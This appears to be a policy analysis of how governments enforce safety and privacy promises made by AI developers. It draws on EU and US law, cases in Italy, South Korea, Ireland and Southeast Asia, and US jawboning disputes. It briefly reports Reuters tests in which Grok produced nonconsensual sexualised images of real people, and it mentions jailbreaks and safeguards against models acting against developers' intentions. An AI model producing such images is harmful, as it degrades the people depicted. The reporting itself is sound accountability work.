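The people best placed to notice the problem had little chance of identifying it. Users who had never seen the screen would not have noticed that it was missing. Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, later estimated that it had lost 6 to 9 million downloads, but at the time the rapid growth of Google's Chrome would have seemed a likely explanation for the fall.

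The fine came to about €37 for each user who missed the screen, compared with about a dollar per user for Twitter. It was about 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue, which is large enough to get a company's attention. But if Microsoft's account is true, a larger fine would have made no difference, because the managers responsible did not know they were breaking the promise. The inequality for when a company gains by keeping a promise covers only companies that know they are breaking one. An outside check would have helped whether or not the managers knew.

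AI developers could easily make the same kind of mistake. They update their models and classifiers often, and a safeguard that worked in one version can fail in the next without anyone intending it. Outsiders can test some of this by trying known jailbreaks on a public model, but they cannot test whether the company told an agency about a jailbreak that only its own staff had found.

### New rules for AI developers

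Regulators have begun to accept binding promises from AI companies under older laws. For example, Ireland's data protection authority obtained a court undertaking from X about the data used to train its Grok model. Three newer arrangements deal directly with AI safety.

Article 93(3) of the EU's AI Act resembles the procedure used against Microsoft. It applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Before doing so, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments there, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". That declaration gives the developer a clearer assurance than Lutnick gave in writing.

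It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a developer for breaking its commitment. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a developer could argue that it offered the commitment and the Commission never requested it. The Commission could probably get around this by formally requesting the same measure and imposing a fine if the developer refused, but that would take longer. EU competition law, by contrast, expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments. It also lists when the Commission may reopen a settled case, which Article 93 does not.

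The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026. In the four months since, it has had little time to complete a dialogue, accept commitments and find that a developer had broken them, so it is too early to judge Article 93(3) by its results.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

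Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and no regulator negotiates or approves it. The developer can later weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. An Australian company would need the regulator's consent to weaken an enforceable undertaking. SB 53 therefore deters a company from secretly ignoring a promise but does much less to stop it from dropping one publicly.

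An early dispute showed how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, so it had complied, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The ACCC would have tried to settle that ambiguity before accepting the promise, whereas in California it surfaced after the release. Watchdog groups can only complain about such a release, because SB 53 gives them no right to sue.

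SB 53 may be more useful for detecting breaches than for punishing them. It protects employees who report certain dangers and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If Microsoft's engineers had known about the missing screen, rules like these might have revealed it sooner.

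OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are closer to the June bargain, because the company needed something from the government. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for shareholders while pursuing a stated mission. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, oversee charities and could have tried to block the change. In October 2025, Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection.

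In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation and could appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

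Bonta and Jennings can enforce these terms by suing, but the announced terms included no schedule of fines. Their leverage weakened once the restructuring went through, because instead of objecting to a plan they would now have to ask a judge to interfere with a corporation in which investors have put a great deal of money. But the promises also changed who holds power inside OpenAI, and that arrangement can keep working without anyone threatening the company. Whether it does depends on the safety committee's willingness to use its veto, which outsiders can hardly assess because the committee need not announce that it has delayed a release. The attorneys general can also question the company privately, so by December 2026 the public had little basis for judging how actively they had supervised it.

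### What Anthropic's promises are missing

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Stated penalty | Changing the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian undertaking | ACCC or ASIC, through a court | Court orders, including repayment of any gain | Needs the regulator's consent |
| Microsoft's EU commitment | European Commission | Up to 10% of turnover | Commission can reopen the case |
| AI Act, Article 93(3) | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, though a developer could dispute it | Article 93 has no rule |
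| SB 53 framework | California Attorney General | Up to $1m per violation | Developer can, if it publishes reasons |
| OpenAI agreements | California and Delaware attorneys general | No fines announced | Notice of significant governance changes |
| June 2026 promises | Commerce Department | New licence requirement | No stated rule |

Compared with a good Australian undertaking, the June promises lack:

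- a single public text that both sides have signed
- a law that makes breaking the promise an offence or lets a court order compliance
- a penalty smaller than taking the models away
- a duty to send officials regular proof of compliance, or an independent expert to check it
- an end date, and a rule for changing the terms before then
- a public record of whether Anthropic has complied

The lack of a single text and the lack of proof of compliance would be the easiest gaps to fix, and they probably matter most. A court could do little without a clear promise to enforce. Australian auditors found that ASIC could produce evidence of nearly all the reports and statements that companies owed it, but had trouble tracking promises that generated no paperwork. If Anthropic had to send CAISI a dated list of significant jailbreaks every quarter, an official could at least notice when the list didn't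 arrive, though someone would still have to check that it was complete.

The June bargain is stronger in one respect. To enforce an undertaking, ASIC has to collect evidence and go to court, while the Commerce Department only has to send a letter. However, officials may hesitate to send one over an ordinary breach.

Lutnick could have obtained a binding promise without a new law. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence, and a company that breaks a condition violates the export regulations and risks a fine. He could have kept the licence requirement and granted Anthropic a broad licence on condition that it report jailbreaks within a set number of days. The risk of a fine would have provided the smaller penalty that the June promises lack. Anthropic had good reason to prefer the June promises, since a conditional licence would have left its two best models under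 formal government control and confirmed a legal theory that it might want to challenge.

Anthropic could also make some of its promises enforceable on its own. If it added its promise to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks to its SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General could seek penalties for a breach even after federal officials had lost interest. The promise would have to concern catastrophic risks to fit the law, and a federal law overriding state AI rules could end the arrangement. Anthropic could also remove the promise later, but it would have to publish its reasons, which the June letters don't require.

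## AI services banned and then restored on promises

Other AI developers had got products restored before Anthropic did by promising to change them. OpenAI made such a bargain with Italy in 2023, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek with South Korea in 2025 and Elon Musk's companies with three Southeast Asian governments in early 2026. In 2024 Musk's X also made a narrower promise to Ireland, about training data rather than access to a service. These governments were worried about privacy and sexual images rather than cyberattacks. But their bargains resemble the June bargain more closely than a police decree does, because the company was losing users every day and could change its product within weeks.

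### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Beyond the bug, he objected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and immediately offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

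After a video meeting and two letters from OpenAI, the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven were due by April 30, including a public notice explaining how OpenAI trained its models on personal data, online tools for objecting to that use or correcting false information, and an age gate for users. The Garante would suspend the ban once OpenAI had met those seven.

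The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by May 15, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. It also had to submit a plan for verifying ages by May 31 and start carrying it out by September 30. The Garante reserved the right to act again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the conditions poorly. Lutnick reserved a similar right in June 2026, but the Garante's conditions made it much clearer what would count as a failure.

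On April 28, OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. It had complied somewhat loosely. The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded minors, but OpenAI admitted users aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The company also said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people. The Garante considered this enough to let the service return, and later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour.

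The information campaign went worse. On May 15 OpenAI reported that the campaign consisted of an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper, notices in the print editions of two newspapers, a web page, and a planned video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected three days later and asked for a proper plan. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but in June the Garante called these below expectations. OpenAI later argued that it had complied, or at worst had misread the order, and that it had little time and few staff for such work.

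OpenAI did better on age verification, though slowly. It sent a list of possible methods on the day of the May deadline. On September 29, one day before the checks had to start, it named an outside company, Yoti, to do them.

These nine conditions make a useful comparison because one regulator imposed them all on OpenAI on the same day. OpenAI at least roughly met the seven it needed to get its Italian users back, and clearly fell short on one of the two that came due afterwards. Timing may not fully explain the difference, since a national media campaign costs money and needed the regulator's approval. But before April 28 OpenAI was certain to stay blocked if it did nothing, while afterwards it only risked being blocked again.

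The Garante continued its investigation without restoring the ban, and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024 and announced that December. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), €5.68 million was for the failed campaign. Another €9 million was for problems with OpenAI's legal basis, transparency and age checks before the ban, and €320,000 was for not reporting the bug to the Garante. OpenAI would therefore have owed most of the fine even if it had kept every promise, although the regulator reduced the penalty because of the improvements. The Garante also ordered a new six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed the decision, which it called "disproportionate", according to the Associated Press' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

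In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the same court annulled the whole decision, including the new campaign, because of jurisdiction rather than OpenAI's conduct. Under EU data protection law, a company operating in several member states answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European base. OpenAI had no such base when Italy blocked ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one on February 15, 2024. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

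The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before the company's base changed. The judge replied that it would have kept its authority only if it had adopted a final decision before the change. The Garante therefore had nine months after the failed campaign in which it could have fined OpenAI without losing its authority, but it did not bring formal charges until January 2024.

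The Tribunale di Roma did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the condition, so the finding of a breach has been neither upheld nor refuted. OpenAI paid no fine for it in the end. The court noted that a national regulator can still take provisional measures in an emergency, so Italy might be able to block ChatGPT again in a crisis. But it would normally have to rely on Ireland to fine OpenAI for an ordinary breach, so a company would have less to fear from neglecting the less urgent conditions.

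### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on January 15, 2025, with a privacy policy available only in Chinese and English. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission soon found that the company was sending users' data abroad without their consent. The data included the text of their prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud platform run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

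The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed these problems. DeepSeek agreed, and its apps disappeared from South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on February 15, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. This restriction was milder than Italy's or Lutnick's, since there was no formal ban and people who already had the app could keep using it.

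DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken South Korean law into account when it launched, and it made most of its changes before the app returned. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek appointed a local representative by late February, let users keep their prompts out of AI training on March 17, submitted a privacy policy in Korean on March 28, and blocked new transfers of prompts to Volcano on April 10. It also introduced age checks during the inspection.

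On April 24 the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data overseas, and keep the Korean policy public. Such recommendations do not bind a company at first, but they count as an enforceable correction order if the company accepts them within ten days, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. DeepSeek then had to report on its compliance within 60 days.

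Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. DeepSeek told the commission that same day that it had complied, so any check of its latest changes must have been brief or come later. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendations, which made them binding, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that it accepted them only partially. If so, the commission would have a weaker case for enforcing the parts DeepSeek did not accept.

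Less is known about how DeepSeek behaved afterwards. The commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year, and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on November 27, 2025. The commission gave its final account of the case during a government competition for the best examples of proactive administration. It presumably believed the case had gone well, but because it was competing for an award, it was not an ideal judge of its own work.

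DeepSeek, by contrast, answered the Garante's questions in January 2025 by saying that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante banned it the next day, and the ban was still in force a year later.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took South Korea more seriously because its regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think South Korea may have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country. If DeepSeek really had no plans for Italy, a ban there did it very little harm.

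Companies also seem more likely to comply when a demand is clear and costs little to meet. On May 21, 2025, the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and the company did so a week later. Greece had no obvious advantage over Italy in bargaining power, but appointing a representative costs little and anyone can see whether a company has done it. Christakis and Raj also suggest that some of DeepSeek's failures may have come from overload, since it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with regulators in more than a dozen countries at once.

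DeepSeek's promises to South Korea did not automatically extend to users elsewhere. By January 2026, it still had not let users of its European service opt out of having their prompts used for training. OpenAI had gone further in 2023, offering its objection form across Europe although the Garante had required it only for people in Italy.

### Ireland and X

X began training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts in May 2024, before it had given all of them a way to object. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, asked the Irish High Court to stop the training. The commission had never before used its power to seek an urgent order of this kind. It wanted to restrict the company's use of data, and Grok stayed available.

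On August 8, before the court ruled, X gave it an undertaking to suspend the use of personal data from European users' posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1. On September 4, X agreed to keep to those terms permanently, and the commission ended the case. Because X made the promise to a court, breaking it would have been far riskier than breaking a promise to Lutnick.

The undertaking was precise, but it covered only data processed during a 12-week period and left open whether X could lawfully train on posts it collected later. X could therefore keep its word and continue the practice that had worried the regulator, as long as it used different posts.

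In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok was lawful. It did not accuse X of breaking the undertaking. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, including children. The 2024 undertaking had not mentioned this danger.

Neither inquiry seems to have produced a penalty by March 2026. When the court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine that month, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarized European enforcement in the field as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The commission had obtained the undertaking in weeks, but at least 18 months later there was still no ruling on the underlying question.

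### Southeast Asia and Grok

In the last days of 2025, people on X started using Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, so they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later that week.

In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures on X to show real people in revealing clothing, and would block some kinds of image generation in countries where they were illegal. It also gave assurances to the three governments. Philippine officials said the developer had promised to remove tools for manipulating images, and Indonesian officials cited a letter in which X described its steps against misuse.

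The Philippines announced on January 21 that it would restore access to Grok. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23 after its communications regulator said X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access conditionally on February 1, saying it could block Grok again if X broke its promises.

During the same weeks, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to turn them into sexualised or humiliating images. They told it that the people in them had not consented.

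| Dates of test | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, so a stricter safeguard was possible.

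X may have tightened its safeguards between the two rounds, which would explain the fall from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the large numbers it had before. X seems to have fixed only the publicly visible part of the problem, since the chatbot still did much the same thing in private conversations.

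The test does not prove that X broke its promises to the three governments, because none of the reporters was in Southeast Asia and X had said that some of its limits would depend on the user's country. Grok may have refused the same requests in Jakarta. Someone there could have tested this in an afternoon, and officials could have published the results before lifting their blocks. In the weeks after Reuters published its findings on February 3, none of the three governments announced a new block.

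### Why the bans did not return

| Case | How specific was the promise? | Who checked it? | Breach found? | Did the restriction return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Nine conditions with deadlines | The Garante | Yes, over the information campaign | No. The Garante imposed a fine, which a court annulled |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Detailed list and a 60-day report | The privacy commission | None announced | No sign of it by November 2025 |
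| X in Ireland | Precise, but limited to data from 12 weeks | The data protection commission | None announced | No, but two inquiries followed |
| Grok in Southeast Asia | Written assurances, described in general terms | National regulators, with separate tests by Reuters | Not by a government | Not in the following weeks |
| Anthropic in the United States | Mostly vague | CAISI tested the safeguards | None announced | No |

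No government in the table is known to have reimposed its restriction. The simplest explanation is that the companies mostly kept their promises. DeepSeek's conduct in South Korea supports this, since it made many of its changes before its app was restored. The lack of new bans does not show that the threats were empty, because the threats may be why the companies complied.

Italy's Garante concluded that OpenAI had broken a condition for lifting the ban, but it fined the company instead of banning the service again. That was sensible, because a new ban would have cut off well over a million Italian users over a poor advertising campaign. But it suggests that *r*, the chance that officials act on a breach they have detected, can be high for a fine and close to zero for a new ban in the same case, and Anthropic's bargain has no penalty smaller than a ban.

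Governments also gave up much of their bargaining power early. OpenAI and DeepSeek each resumed service the same day they reported complying, so the regulator had to check the details while the product was already back in use. A regulator that wants something difficult would do better to require it before lifting the restriction. Users would stay cut off for longer, and some changes take months, but the regulator could reduce the disruption by restoring access in stages, as Lutnick did in June 2026.

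There are too few cases to give a reliable rate of re-imposition. Italy, South Korea, the three Southeast Asian countries and the United States each restricted access, and none is known to have reimposed its restriction. If the six cases were independent, that record would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, the 95% confidence limit. But the three Southeast Asian blocks were not independent, because they all concerned Grok in the same month. Counting them as one leaves four cases and raises the limit to 53%.

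A company deciding whether to break a promise needs to know how often a ban returns after officials find a breach, and even that figure does not measure this. Only Italy offers a clear example. Most cases were also followed for only a short time, and no new government had inherited a bargain and decided whether to honour it. The table also leaves out companies that refused to promise anything, although DeepSeek's ban in Italy shows that a restriction can last when no bargain follows.

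### Promises that outsiders can test

The cases also differ in how much an outsider could find out. Anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT in May 2023 and see whether it showed a privacy notice and asked for a date of birth. Nine journalists could test Grok's image safeguards with ordinary accounts. Neither check required the companies' permission or access to their records.

DeepSeek's promise to delete prompts held by Volcano is much harder to verify. A researcher might be able to see where the app sends data from a phone, but could not see whether copies remained on a server in China. X's undertaking is also hard to verify, because a conversation with Grok will rarely reveal which posts X used to train it. For promises like these, the lack of a reported breach is weak evidence of compliance.

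In June 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Fable 5's classifier working, which officials can test, and to report jailbreaks. If officials judge the company mainly by such tests, it will have a strong reason to maintain the classifier and a weaker one to keep reporting jailbreaks that only its own staff have seen.

An outside test still helps only if someone runs it and a government responds to the result. The information campaign promised in Italy was the most public of the promises, because it was meant to reach millions of people. The Garante noticed within three days that the promise had not been kept, but took almost 18 months to impose a penalty. By then, according to the court, Ireland had jurisdiction over the case.

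## Jawboning: promises won by informal pressure

Italy's Garante published its nine conditions for OpenAI, but officials can often get a promise without writing anything down. A regulator might suggest in a speech that broadcasters act before Congress does, or a cabinet secretary might phone a chief executive and ask for a product to be withdrawn. The company knows what the official could do if it refuses, so the official may not need to say it. The June dispute began with this kind of jawboning in the hours before Lutnick sent his letter.

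An official's power over a company may have little to do with what he is asking it to do. A regulator who wants less violence on television may be unable to ban it, but he can make trouble over a station's licence. The company has to guess how likely he is to do that (r) and how much it would hurt (L) in the inequality for when keeping a promise is in its interest. A company under a suspended penalty can read the terms, but one that gets a phone call can judge only from the official's tone and what happened to the last company that refused.

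### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise companies and ask them to change, but under the First Amendment they may not use threats to suppress speech, even by pressuring a third party. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles, including *Peyton Place*, that it considered unfit for anyone under 18. It thanked the distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor pulled the books from shops and returned them to the publishers.

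The commission had no power to punish anyone and said it was only giving advice. The Court rejected that description because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The distributor had complied with the commission, and the publishers brought the case.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court considered a regulator who did have the power to punish. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would overlook various infractions if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this would be unconstitutional if true, even though some of the NRA's insurance really was illegal in New York. They treated four questions as a useful guide to whether an official has coerced a company:

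- How did the official word the request, and in what tone?
- Did the official have regulatory power over the company?
- Did the company take the request as a threat?
- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

The NRA gained little from this victory. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users had complained that the Biden administration pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far. To get an injunction, at least one plaintiff had to show that a platform would probably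 restrict their posts in the near future because of pressure from an official. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had sometimes done so before officials asked, so the plaintiffs could not prove who was responsible.

A company under pressure knows who called and what it changed afterwards, so it can prove this more easily than outsiders, who seldom know what was said.

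All three cases were about speech, whereas most AI safety promises are about conduct, such as delaying a release or reporting a jailbreak. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech and that a threat to keep the model offline is censorship, but it would have to win that argument before it could rely on *Bantam Books*.

### Why neither side can enforce the promise

If a company breaks a promise it made over the phone, officials cannot ask a judge to enforce it, since no statute or court order makes it binding. They can only use the power they hinted at, and they need a lawful reason to use it. A broken private promise may not be one. If the promise concerned speech, giving that reason in court would also help the company prove coercion.

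The company has little protection either. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only an agency's final actions, and a request is usually not one. Courts also rarely enforce an official's verbal assurance. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a federal agency's local representatives told Idaho farmers that the agency would insure their reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed the crop, and the agency refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has promised more than he was authorised to. People familiar with the talks reported that US officials verbally promised to lift the June export controls, but Anthropic probably could not have enforced that promise.

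### Family viewing

In 1974, congressional committees told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, to report on what it was doing about sex and violence on television. The FCC had very little power to censor programmes. That November its chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three national networks and urged them to deal with the problem themselves. In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters changed its code, effective that September, to keep programmes unsuitable for families out of the early evening, until 9 p.m. on the East Coast.

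Writers, directors, actors and producers sued because the policy limited what they could make for the early evening. CBS had already moved the comedy *All in the Family* to a later slot. The networks, which were sued alongside the FCC, insisted they had adopted the policy voluntarily. A company that has given in to pressure often has reason to deny it, since complaining would antagonise the regulator. In this case, admitting it might also have cost the networks damages.

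Judge Warren Ferguson ruled in November 1976 that Wiley's pressure had violated the First Amendment. He left each network free to keep the policy or drop it, as long as it decided for itself. It is hard to see how anyone could have checked whether a network had done so, because one that kept the policy might have come to believe in it or might still have been worried about its licences.

An appeals court vacated the ruling in 1979. It had serious concerns about regulation by informal pressure, but held that the plaintiffs should have taken their complaint to the FCC first. In 1983 the FCC concluded that Wiley, its former chairman, had not acted improperly, but no court ever gave a final answer on whether he had broken the law. By 1983 the broadcasters' association had also scrapped its whole code, including the promise, because of a separate antitrust case.

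### The law firms' pledges

In early 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms that had employed or represented people he considered opponents. The orders restricted the lawyers' access to federal buildings, suspended their security clearances and threatened their clients' government contracts. Paul, Weiss received one on March 14. Six days later Trump announced that he would withdraw it and that the firm would do $40 million of free legal work for causes they both supported, such as helping veterans.

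By April 11, eight more firms had made similar deals, although Trump had not issued an order against any of them. They pledged $100 million or $125 million each, which brought the total to $940 million. Some had received letters from a federal agency asking about their diversity programmes, but the orders against other firms were probably frightening enough to make them seek a deal.

The two sides soon described the deals differently. The version Paul, Weiss sent to its staff did not match Trump's announcement, notably on diversity policies. Trump suggested that the firms could help with coal leasing and trade negotiations, while several firms told members of Congress that they would keep choosing their own cases. The announced terms did not specify who would count the hours. A firm that values its lawyers' time at $1,500 an hour would reach $100 million after about 67,000 hours, and might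 count work it would have done anyway.

In August 2025, The New York Times reported that Paul, Weiss and Kirkland & Ellis were doing work for the Commerce Department, including on trade deals. It is unclear how much of the $940 million the firms have delivered, because the announced terms did not require anyone to publish a total.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. Perkins Coie won its case 57 days after Trump signed the order against it. By the end of June 2025, four different judges in Washington had permanently blocked the orders against the four firms. The government appealed.

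In hindsight, the firms that settled seem to have overestimated how much resisting would harm them. But they could not be sure judges would act so quickly, and a law firm's clients can leave in days. The chairman of Paul, Weiss told his staff that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. Settling may also prove cheaper than the published sums suggest if nobody checks the hours.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

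Two weeks after Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, announced that the company would start by releasing the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

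About 20 organisations got access. OpenAI did not disclose which ones, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, while The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had approved each one. If The Next Web is right, officials were deciding who could buy an American company's product under an executive order. That order described participation as voluntary, as AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) pointed out.

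While CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on July 9, thirteen days after the preview started. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

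Under the four questions from *Vullo*, the evidence that this was coercion is mixed. Officials are not known to have threatened OpenAI, and both sides described the talks politely. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a rival's best models off the market, and OpenAI agreed to an arrangement it openly disliked. A judge would need to know what officials said in private, and OpenAI had no reason to help a judge find out because it got its broad release within two weeks.

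If customers who were not on the list had sued, they would have found it easier than the *Murthy* plaintiffs did to show that the government was responsible, since OpenAI had publicly attributed the limit to it. But the limit ended so soon that a court would probably have dismissed their case as moot.

### Britain's early access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico broke the story on September 24. Reuters reported that the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From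 British Testers*, 2026).

A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had typically tested models before their public release. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or US testers had usually finished early enough for the British to test the models before release too.

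Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and foreign partners access, much as it had written about Mythos 5 in the summer. Developers had let the institute test their models voluntarily, so Britain had no legal means of insisting on access when an informal request from Washington interrupted the arrangement.

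On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted its restriction on Britain's testing of AI models. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which said the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have objected publicly, so the restriction seems to have ended at Britain's request.

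Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their models, while the other reports called it a request. After June, Anthropic may not have seen much difference between an order and a request.

### Anthropic's refusal at the Pentagon

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused a demand from the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using a government version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

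On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes his threats. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other as judgements about security, and make more sense as attempts to frighten Anthropic into signing.

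Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning, Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here". Michael had just written the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

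Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August Lin struck down the designation under one of them, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also struck down Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them.

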